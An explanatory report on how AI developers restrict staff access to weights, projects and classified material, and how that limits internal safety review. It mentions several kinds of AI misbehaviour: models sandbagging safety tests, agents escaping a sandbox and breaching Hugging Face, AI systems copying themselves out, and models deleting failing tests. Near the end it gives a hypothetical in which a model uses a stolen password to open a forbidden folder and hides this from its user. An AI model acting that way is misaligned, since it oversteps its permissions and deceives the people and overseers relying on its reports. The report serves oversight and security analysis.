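# Information barriers and access tiers inside AI developers, and their effect on internal safety review

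## What an internal safety review needs to know, and why developers keep secrets from their own staff

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use information barriers, which are rules or technical controls that stop some staff from seeing what other staff know about those models. These barriers usually follow the need-to-know principle, under which people see information only if their task requires it. In practice, developers assign staff to access tiers, which are permission levels that determine which systems, records and conversations each person can access.

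An internal safety review is a developer's own assessment of whether to train a model further, use it internally or release it. Reviewers work from the project record, meaning the documents, logs, data and decisions from which someone could reconstruct a system's history. The company is trying to keep much of that same record from leaking. There is little public evidence that an information barrier has ever caused a review to fail. There is much more about the rules, including what developers protect, from whom, and what their reviewers have to establish.

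### What developers protect, and what a reviewer wants from it

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Anyone who copies the finished file can run the model on their own hardware. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of its whole investment in data, algorithms and computing power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists model weights, training data and customer data as its critical assets. A reviewer is interested in more than these. Developers seldom explain who would want to steal each item, so the middle column below is partly inference.

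| Information | Who would gain from stealing it | The safety question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | States, criminals and rivals who want the model without its maker's controls | What can the model do when testers push it as hard as an attacker would? |
| Architecture (the internal design of a model) | Rivals, who would save themselves years of experiments | Can anyone follow how the model reaches an answer, or does part of the work happen in a form nobody can read? |
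| Training data and methods | Rivals, and anyone hoping to plant something in the data | Did training reward the behaviour that now worries the reviewer? Had the model already seen the test questions? |
| Evaluation results | Rivals measuring their distance, attackers looking for useful capabilities | Has the model crossed a danger threshold? |
| Transcripts of what a model wrote and did | Rivals, who can train their own models on them, and thieves after customer data | How did the model get its result, and did it cheat? |
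| Incident logs | Attackers, who would learn where the defences gave way | Has this happened before, and did the repair hold? |

An internal safety review needs more than evaluation results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, lists "sandbagging" among the problems the company is still studying. Sandbagging means that a model performs differently in a safety test than it does in real conditions. A score cannot rule this out, so a reviewer would want the transcripts behind it, including the model's chain of thought (its written intermediate reasoning).

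OpenAI's monitoring shows how transcripts can help a safety review. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company first runs probes on a model's internal activity, then has other models examine its reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can go through the full transcript to decide whether a human should step in. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later used logs of the incident to replay the activity through the new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The test couldn't have been run without those logs, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a new incident, because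 OpenAI was testing its own system on one it already understood.

A reviewer may also need to know a model's lineage, the chain of earlier models, training data, training runs and interventions that produced it. Once OpenAI has found that a model falls below its "High" danger threshold, it will ordinarily ask for no extra safety measures on models derived from that one, for instance by fine-tuning or compression, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. This avoids much repeated work, but the verdict on a new model can then rest on a verdict about its parent, which a reviewer without access to the parent's file has to take on trust.

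### Who carries out the review

OpenAI (2025) named several kinds of safety specialists in an update on its voluntary commitments before the Paris AI summit. A preparedness team forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, and safety and alignment researchers study whether models reliably follow human intent. Platform safety teams monitor how models behave in public use and pass on what they learn.

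Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, evaluators run each covered model through automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report, along with any observation that should change how a reader interprets them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional body of internal leaders, which can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The two thresholds are "High" and "Critical". High capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical capability creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and the framework requires safeguards while such a model is still in development.

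A Safeguards Report then covers how harm could come about, how well the planned protections work and how much risk remains. Its authors should also record "any notable limitations with the information provided". This is the most direct place to tell the advisory group about gaps in the record, though the authors can only report gaps they know about.

The advisory group makes recommendations to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the committee would become an independent oversight body led by Zico Kolter. The committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Other employees may ask for a summary of the test results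 and the group's recommendation, but not the full record, and the summary is subject to limits on highly sensitive information.

OpenAI is revising that 2025 framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The newest account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dates from 18 November and describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by OpenAI's own employees, and external release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and the company has begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its setting. OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas the 2025 framework had the group review every deployment in scope. One phrase in a blog post is too little evidence to conclude that the group's role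 has been reduced, but the finished framework will have to make that role clear.

Anthropic organises its review around risk reports, which are a developer's written arguments about the danger its models pose. They are often published with redactions, meaning that parts have been removed or paraphrased. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has separate provisions for the procedures behind these reports, for redactions, and for the timing and access of external reviewers. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that chooses part of its board, has had the power to request an external review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The company also has a history of naming a responsible individual, the Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*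 traces this post from the first policy of 2023 through version 2.2.

Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sends its plans for handling a dangerous capability to internal councils, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence.

In all these arrangements, reviewers at higher levels see less of the underlying evidence. An evaluator may have read the transcripts. An advisory group mostly reads reports about them, though OpenAI's is also supposed to review "all other relevant materials". A board committee may see little more than a conclusion and the reasons for it. If the evaluator never saw an earlier incident log, nobody at a higher level is likely to notice that it is missing.

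### The case for keeping secrets from staff

The security argument for restricting access is strong, and it does not depend on distrusting safety researchers. A developer cannot recall a copied file of weights. Whoever holds the copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to drop its refusals. Outsiders can bribe, threaten or trick employees who can reach the file, so limiting the number of people with access reduces the opportunities for theft.

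Nevo and colleagues at RAND gave this reasoning the form that much of the industry now uses. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to the summary in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. From there they defined five security levels. The levels describe the enemy a developer could withstand:

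- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who take an opportunity when they find one.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the routine operations of the most capable states.
- SL5: those same states when the theft is a top priority.

A developer that wants to reach the third level, SL3, has to plan for theft by its own staff, and an information barrier inside the company is one of the obvious tools for preventing it.

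No developer publishes its security level. In the undated talk *Security*, a speaker at an event of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If that is about right, much of the work is in protecting against insiders, and a determined state could still get in. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework ties its recommended protections to the RAND levels. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes how the SL5 Task Force has been prototyping ways to turn the top level into a standard that companies could adopt. The post also counts AI systems that copy themselves out as a third kind of threat, alongside states and insiders.

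OpenAI's rules follow the same logic. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company plans for "external and internal adversaries" and limits access by job function and need-to-know. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, detailed logging and approval by more than one person. The controls also tighten as models improve. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out in August 2026 that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter requirements for isolated test environments, restricted tools and better-protected weights. This makes review difficult, because the company has the most reason to restrict access to the models that most need thorough review.

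### One theft and its outcome

Insider theft has happened at an AI developer. Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019 and gave him access to confidential material on the computing systems it uses to train AI. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, drawing on the prosecution's case, reports that he uploaded files from Google's network to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. In their 2025 indictment, prosecutors alleged that he took more than 1,000 files. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

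By then he had founded a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a line about Google's computing platform from a company document that prosecutors cited: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's Google identity card to make Ding appear to be at his office while he was in China promoting the company.

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) reports that he found no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less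 one day in prison, exceeding the standard range of zero to six months, which he thought too lenient. He also ordered restitution of more than $189,000. Ding is appealing. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding.

The case shows that an employee with ordinary access can remove valuable secrets for most of a year. Some companies will doubt that a sentence of that length is much of a deterrent, which is a reason to invest in prevention. But people cite the case for more than it shows. The prosecution failed on the charge of theft by a state, and Ding took infrastructure designs, not model weights. He also wasn't a safety reviewer looking into another team's project. His job gave him access to confidential infrastructure data, so a need-to-know rule would have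 let him see at least some of what he took. Logging who copies what and setting alarms for bulk uploads would address his method more directly than shutting out reviewers.

Of the items in the table above, the argument for secrecy is strongest for weights, which a reviewer can usually test through a controlled interface without being able to copy them. It is weaker for an old incident log, whose theft would embarrass a company and might help an attacker but would not give anyone the model. Training methods are the hardest to judge, because a rival could use them immediately but a reviewer may be unable to explain a model's behaviour without them.

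### Company secrets and state secrets

Companies set all of the barriers described so far themselves. A company enforces them through employment contracts, confidentiality agreements and access controls, and can change them when it likes. An executive who decides that a reviewer should see a restricted project can arrange a read-in the same afternoon, which formally gives a named person access.

Criminal law also backs these private rules, as it did in Ding's case. Each count of trade-secret theft carries up to ten years in prison, and each count of economic espionage up to fifteen, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. But those offences punish stealing, and an employee who only reads a colleague's file against company policy would ordinarily be disciplined by a manager rather than prosecuted.

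Under state classification, the government, not the company, decides who may see the information. Unauthorised disclosure can be a crime, and a company cannot waive the rules for a reviewer it trusts. Developers already face this limit when assessing nuclear risk. OpenAI acknowledges that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, and that nobody outside a classified setting can fully study how such weapons are developed. A reviewer could therefore have every permission the company can give and still be unable to finish the nuclear part of the assessment.

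A record's custodian is the person or team that decides who may see it. The reviewer who signs the safety judgement is often someone else. Can they judge a system soundly if they are allowed to see only part of its history?

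## How developers divide access among their own staff

AI developers can close off a whole project, tie permissions to people's jobs, or guard some types of data more tightly than others. These restrictions determine which part of a system's history reviewers see, which affects whether they can judge the system. OpenAI uses all three methods to some extent, but its best-known barrier is the one it put around a single project in 2024.

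### Information tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its internal security, including through "information tenting", which requires employees to be read in to a sensitive project before they can work on it or discuss it. The newspaper's example was o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the tents cut teams off from one another's code, data and conversations. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, adds that only employees cleared for Strawberry could discuss it in shared office space.

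OpenAI also put fingerprint scanners on some office areas, tightened entry to its data centres and kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. Other internal systems follow a "deny-by-default" rule, so they stay offline until someone approves a connection. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* says this is meant to keep weights from leaking. The company also vets its staff more strictly, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which reproduces the opening of the newspaper's article.

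The tents made work harder for some employees. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports frustrated teams and slower collaboration. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said that OpenAI had gradually begun to give more people access to only the things they needed. That change would matter to a safety reviewer. Under the early rule, a reviewer who needed a single training log would have had to ask for access to the entire project, a much bigger request that is easier to refuse.

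All of these accounts are based on one article that relied on unnamed people close to the company, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also differ in places. City AM describes OpenAI developing Strawberry in an isolated offline environment, while the other outlets describe offline systems without connecting them to that project.

The motive is also unclear. The Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI sped up the work after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "distillation", or training one model on another's outputs. Tents would do little to prevent this, because a customer can collect a model's outputs without stealing anything from inside the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was investing heavily in security and was not responding to a specific breach. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid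 OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, suggests another possible motive: Meta was hiring away OpenAI's developers with very large bonuses. This is a guess, but tenting fits it rather well, because it limits what departing developers know and could take with them.

### A restricted project from beginning to end

OpenAI had some of these controls in place before the newspaper wrote about them. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, which the company published in June 2024, describes its permission system and a rule that blocked outgoing traffic by default. The post and the press accounts together cover much of the procedure for a restricted project, though neither sets it out in full.

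A project first gets a code name. The press accounts don't identify who at OpenAI decides that a project needs one. Code names are meant to limit what other employees learn, so someone who overhears "Strawberry", the code name for o1, learns only that something by that name exists. A code name can also hide the project from a later reviewer, who may search old messages for "o1" and miss every conversation in which the team used "Strawberry".

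Press accounts leave out who has the final say over which employees are on an access list, and whether a refused employee can appeal. OpenAI has disclosed more about the technical permissions that put such a list into effect. Its AccessManager service sends each request to the approvers named in a written policy. The policy can be strict or flexible depending on what the employee wants to access. Model weights are at the strict end and require multiple approvals.

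AccessManager also helps employees decide what access to request. They search for a resource, and a language model (GPT-4, when OpenAI described the service) suggests a narrow role that would give access to it. A human checks the suggestion. OpenAI wanted to stop employees from relying on broad roles that give them far more access than they need. The search could be quite useful to a reviewer outside a project, since it would show that a record exists and how to request it. OpenAI didn't say whether tented projects appear in the results. If they don't, the reviewer would have to already know about a tented project's record to request it.

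The project's code and chat channels need separate permissions, and the rule about shared office space restricts conversation, which software can't control. That rule matters because much of what people know about a project is never written down. A reviewer might ordinarily learn over lunch that a training run had gone strangely. If the team isn't allowed to talk about the project, the reviewer must rely on the written record, which may also be restricted.

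How a restriction ends is the least documented step. In AccessManager, permissions for sensitive resources expire after a set time unless someone renews them. That limits the damage from a stolen account, but it doesn't open the project to anyone else. Releasing a model reveals that it exists, but its training methods may stay valuable for years. None of the accounts of Strawberry reports that OpenAI opened the project's records to other staff after releasing o1. A reviewer of a later model might need those records to trace that model's lineage, and by then the team's permissions could have lapsed and the records' original custodian could have moved to another job.

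### Chat permissions and the search for leakers

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, calls the company "a very secretive place" in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) and says he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. He writes that for workplace chat the company had "a handful of slack workspaces with various permissions", and that it guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* describes strict compartments with "layered permissions", which is stronger than anything he wrote.

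Chat permissions matter more at OpenAI than at most companies. French-Owen says everything ran on Slack and that he received about ten emails in his whole time there. If he is right, much of the record of why teams made their decisions is in their chat channels. A reviewer who had every evaluation report but no access to those channels could miss objections that staff raised there.

He also describes openness between teams. His team built Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when the team needed help to meet its launch date, two engineers from ChatGPT joined the next day. Much of the company's code was in one giant repository. These details suggest that OpenAI did not close every team off from the others. Most likely, tents covered a small number of research projects, while product teams worked more freely. French-Owen warns that teams varied a lot and that he saw only a small part of the company.

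OpenAI reportedly uses its record of who can see what to find leakers. The evidence is one unnamed person's account to The Information, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. When a news story about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The model looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists the people who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

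If the report is accurate, each additional permission also makes an employee a possible suspect in more leaks. A safety reviewer with access to ten projects would be a possible suspect whenever any of them leaked, so a cautious reviewer has some reason not to ask for access. The report also suggests that reading across much of the company is technically possible, at least for an AI system used by the security team. It is not known whether this version of ChatGPT can see inside tented projects, or whether safety staff have anything similar.

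### How Anthropic guards its weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's controls on weights in more detail. It covers the security standard that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person must then authorise the request when the employee makes it, and the permission expires automatically after a limited period. More generally, Anthropic assigns permissions by role and tries to give each role only what it needs.

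The standard classifies insiders by their access to the systems that process weights. A "basic" insider has no access, permanent or temporary, while a "sophisticated" insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promises strong controls against basic insiders but puts sophisticated ones outside the scope of this standard, along with states that target the company specifically. So whenever Anthropic lets another reviewer request access to those systems, it adds one more person to the group outside the standard's scope. That security risk is a fair reason to keep the group small. A reviewer who only wants to read transcripts or an old incident log doesn't need that access if the company stores those records somewhere else.

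Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environments where it keeps model weights. It calls this control preliminary and hopes eventually to set the limit so low that a thief would have great difficulty copying a model before the company noticed. The method depends on weights being very large files. A folder of incident reports is small enough to pass under any practical limit, so a company that wants to protect it has to restrict who reads it or watch closely who copies it. This is awkward for safety review, because limiting the number of readers is one of the few ways to protect the written records that reviewers want. Weights are more dangerous to lose than anything else, but network controls can partly protect them.

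Anthropic focuses on model weights in this account and only briefly mentions that its wider security programme covers other intellectual property. It gives no rule for who may read training records or incident logs. The controls described date from May 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind them, so the details may have changed.

### By project, by role or by type of data

These controls follow three designs, which have very different effects on a safety team that needs to compare one project with another.

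| Design | How a person gets access | What a safety team can read across projects |
|---|---|---|
| By project | Someone reads a named person in to one project at a time | Nothing, until it gets a separate read-in for each project |
| By role | Permissions come with the job | Whatever the safety role includes, in every project that the role covers |
| By type of data | Each type of record has its own rule | Any type of record that the company leaves open to the team, from every project |

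Suppose a reviewer notices that a new model deletes failing tests instead of fixing the code, and wants to know whether earlier models did the same. If the company restricts access by project, the reviewer has to find out which earlier projects are relevant and persuade each custodian to grant access. The custodians may not know why the request matters, because they can't see the new project. If the company has a safety role with broad read access, a reviewer in that role can search the earlier projects directly. If the company restricts access by type of data, the reviewer might be able to read every incident log but no training recipes, and so could find out that the behaviour had appeared twice before but not what caused it.

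Project tents are therefore the worst of the three for reading across projects but the best at containing a leak, because a careless or dishonest employee can only give away the projects on their own list. A broad safety role gives reviewers the most freedom, but an attacker who took over one reviewer's account could read everything that reviewer could. Roles also don't stop employees from stealing material they can access for their ordinary work, as Linwei Ding's case at Google showed.

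Dividing access by type of data looks like the best compromise for safety review. A company can keep weights under the tightest control and still open its incident logs and evaluation transcripts to reviewers from every project. It would still be hard to decide how tightly to restrict training methods.

In practice, companies combine these designs, and how they combine them can matter more than which ones they choose. OpenAI's AccessManager grants roles and applies stricter policies to weights, while tenting adds lists of people for particular projects. If an employee has to satisfy every rule at once, someone in a safety role who isn't on a project's list can't read its material, even if the role would otherwise allow it, so a job title with "safety" in it reveals little about what its holder can read.

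### Whether safety staff get in by default

Strawberry would be the natural test of whether OpenAI admits safety staff to its most secret projects, but none of the accounts of the Financial Times article mentions whether safety researchers were on the list. French-Owen says that many people at OpenAI worked on safety systems, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and bioweapons, but he doesn't say which projects they could access. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI limits the use of unreleased models to "authorized personnel" and promises to review their access regularly, but doesn't specify whether safety teams count as authorised.

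OpenAI could hardly have tested o1 for dangerous capabilities without letting some safety staff use the model, so this silence isn't evidence that it kept them out. It is harder to establish when they became involved and how much they could read. A reviewer who joins at the start of a project can follow a problem as it develops, but one who arrives just before release, with permission to test the finished model, has to reconstruct that history from whatever the team hands over.

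OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face attack, comes closest to giving safety staff a default role. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out some training runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

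This lets safety staff see across projects without waiting for a project leader to invite them in. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it watches. But an alert concerns what a model is doing now, and the company doesn't specify whether the people who receive it may also open the project's older logs. The same post announces cuts to "standing privileges", the permissions that employees hold all the time, so staff may have to request more of the access they need. Thirty minutes is not long to get such a request approved, and a safety researcher who can't see whether the same alert went off last month will find it harder to tell whether this one is a false alarm.

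## When the state classifies part of the work

AI developers encounter state classification in tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and on the classified networks where the US military runs their models. They can't waive it for their own reviewers.

### Nuclear tests with secret questions

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risk. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, called such testing a "national security imperative" in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic turned to the agency because the company would struggle to assess this risk alone.

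Anthropic's earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, described the results the company received from classified testing as high-level metrics and guidance. These would give a reviewer at the company a judgement on the model and some advice, but not the questions or the experts' marks for each answer. The arrangement may have changed since then.

The two organisations also built a classifier, an AI system that sorts nuclear conversations into concerning and harmless ones. The agency withheld classified information from Anthropic, which in turn withheld its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, the agency supplied example prompts, which the company used to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, and Anthropic now runs it on Claude's traffic.

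Anthropic's staff can presumably read these test cases, which makes the classifier much easier to review than the model evaluations. But the cases all derive from examples the agency was willing to hand over. If the most worrying questions are classified, the 96% may be a poor guide to how the classifier would handle them.

### What a result is worth without its questions

If the agency tells a developer that its new model gave no dangerous answers, the result is useful even to a reviewer who never sees the questions. People who know how nuclear weapons work have examined the model, and secret questions are unlikely to have leaked into its training data. If the agency gave an earlier model the same test under the same conditions, the developer can also compare the two scores, and a sharp rise would be a warning.

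A clean result is more reassuring the more questions the agency asked. If a model has a probability *p* of answering any one question dangerously, the probability that it answers *n* independent questions with no dangerous answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that probability at 5% gives a rough upper limit for *p* of 3/*n*. After 30 clean answers, the true rate could still be about 10%, and after 300 it could be about 1%. This assumes that the questions are a fair sample of what a weapon-builder would ask. A reviewer who doesn't know *n* can't calculate even this rough limit.

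A good score can also have several causes. The model may not know the answers, it may know them and refuse, or it may be sandbagging. A thief who copied the weights could train away the refusals, so a reviewer deciding how tightly to guard the weights needs to know which cause produced the score. The transcripts would help, but they might contain classified information. The agency could probably say how many questions it asked, and whether it tested a version of the model trained not to refuse, without revealing anything about weapons.

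The argument for keeping the questions secret is good. A well-chosen question about weapon design can reveal which problem a designer has to solve, and the marking scheme may contain the solution. A developer that held both would become a target for states it may not be able to keep out. The agency is also independent of the company. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues for independent assessment because developers that report on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest. She was talking about military contracts, but the nuclear tests partly provide the independent assessment she wants.

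The objection is that the developer relies on a verdict it can't check. If the testers prompted the model badly or marked an answer wrongly, the company's reviewers couldn't find out. This matters most when the verdict is "safe", because wrongly clearing a dangerous model could leave it without safeguards, which is worse than adding safeguards nobody needed.

The developer also depends on the agency's willingness to keep testing. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the NNSA then told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders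 to the company. In describing those orders, the court doesn't specify whether they covered the nuclear evaluations. If they did, a dispute unrelated to nuclear risk deprived Anthropic of a safety check it can't perform itself. In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company.

### How a US clearance works

A person can't apply for a US security clearance alone; a government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them for work that requires one. The contractor also needs a facility clearance. Anthropic obtained one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting, the court noted. Once an applicant is sponsored, investigators examine their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Applicants ordinarily have to be US citizens, which is a serious restriction for companies that recruit researchers internationally.

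The main classification levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a disclosure could do. Some intelligence and military programmes also require separate approval. The Department of Energy has its own clearances for nuclear weapons data, so a researcher with clearance for a military network might still need approval to read the NNSA's test questions.

A clearance only makes someone eligible to see classified information. Need-to-know also applies, as it does inside the companies, but the custodian of classified information answers to the government.

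People with clearances sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose what they learn to anyone without authorisation, including their own chief executive. A cleared safety researcher could see a model do something alarming on a military network and be unable to mention it in the company's review of the same model. Cleared staff can report wrongdoing through some protected channels, but those reports go to inspectors general and Congress, and seldom to a colleague who could retrain the model.

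### What developers can see on military networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for the armed forces. By May 2026 eight companies had agreed to deploy their technology on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Anthropic was not among them, though the military had been using its models for some time.

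Anthropic can see very little of that use. National security customers get Claude Gov, a separate set of models, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but the court found that Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and that the scoring system can't intervene. The company's usage policy is "a purely contractual limit" that it can't enforce technically. Once the military has deployed a model, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

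Anthropic had a strong interest in making this case. The Pentagon had called it a supply chain risk, partly on the theory that the company could sabotage Claude during a military operation, and the best defence was to show that it couldn't reach the model. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes an April court filing in which the company said it had no visibility and no "kill switch". The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence and later backed away from its claim of a backdoor, so the account is probably reliable. The dispute also shows why giving developers more access is difficult. A connection that let Anthropic's safety team read logs or stop a misbehaving model would look to the military much like the backdoor it feared.

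OpenAI claims to have kept more control. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company's models will run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates itself. The stack includes classifiers that OpenAI can update, and the company says the design will let it verify independently that the military respects its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Engineers with clearances will help the government use the system, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop".

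That explicitly provides for cleared safety staff, but OpenAI's statement doesn't specify how many of these researchers there are, whether they can read full logs or only the classifiers' alerts, or what they may tell colleagues who have no clearance. The contract may cover some of this. The Intercept obtained an amendment dated 27 February under which OpenAI's engineers can work inside combatant commands, but the government had redacted an entire section headed "System Oversight".

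The documents the outlet received from Google's and xAI's deals have no such section. This is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reports that Google's contract denies the company "any right to control or veto" lawful government decisions. Hundreds of Google employees had asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, arguing that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge.

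In March, after OpenAI had published only parts of its agreement, The Intercept (2026) objected that outsiders could not verify the company's claims. A later dispute shows that verification is hard even with documents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would not force the company to override a model's refusals. But Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document with a request for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The final wording matters to safety reviewers because a refusal can indicate that someone tried to misuse the model.

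### What a developer can do about misuse

If OpenAI learns that the military has broken the agreement, it can terminate the contract. Because it runs the safety stack, it could presumably also adjust the classifiers to block a particular use, though its statement doesn't describe how that would work during an operation. Anthropic's options are weaker. It can complain, rely on its contract or decline to supply the next model, but the model already deployed will keep working.

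Even asking questions can be risky. One of the Pentagon's grounds for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk was that an unnamed executive, while talking to a military software vendor, had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. The court found no evidence that the company had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it. Anthropic won the case, but only after months in which agencies across the government cut it off, so another developer might well decide not to ask how its technology is being used.

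### A hypothetical incident on a classified network

Suppose a military analyst uses a model to summarise intelligence reports on a Secret network. The model doesn't have permission to open one of the folders, so it uses another user's password, which it found in a file, and leaves this out of its summary. The developer's safety team would want to know that the model had bypassed the restriction and not reported it.

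The analyst may never notice, because the summary looks fine, so the incident could go unreported. Automated safeguards might miss it too. Claude Gov scores prompts, and the analyst's prompt was harmless. OpenAI describes its classifiers as a check on its three limits, and using a stolen password crosses none of them. The network's own security logs are more likely to catch it, but they would show the folder being opened under the other user's name, so investigators might suspect that person first.

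If they work out that the model did it, the agency has to decide whether to tell the developer. Neither OpenAI's statement nor the court's account of Claude Gov mentions a duty to do so. Customers do report some problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the agency to fix it. But users have a reason to report a refusal because it gets in their way, while the analyst in this example got a good summary and has nothing to complain about.

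Suppose the agency does tell an OpenAI engineer who works alongside the unit. The engineer must have a clearance at the right level and a need to know about this operation. If the folder belongs to a more restricted programme, its custodian can refuse to release the log, and the engineer will know only that something went wrong. If the engineer can see the log, they can bring in a cleared safety researcher, provided the company has one with the right approvals and a secure place for them to talk.

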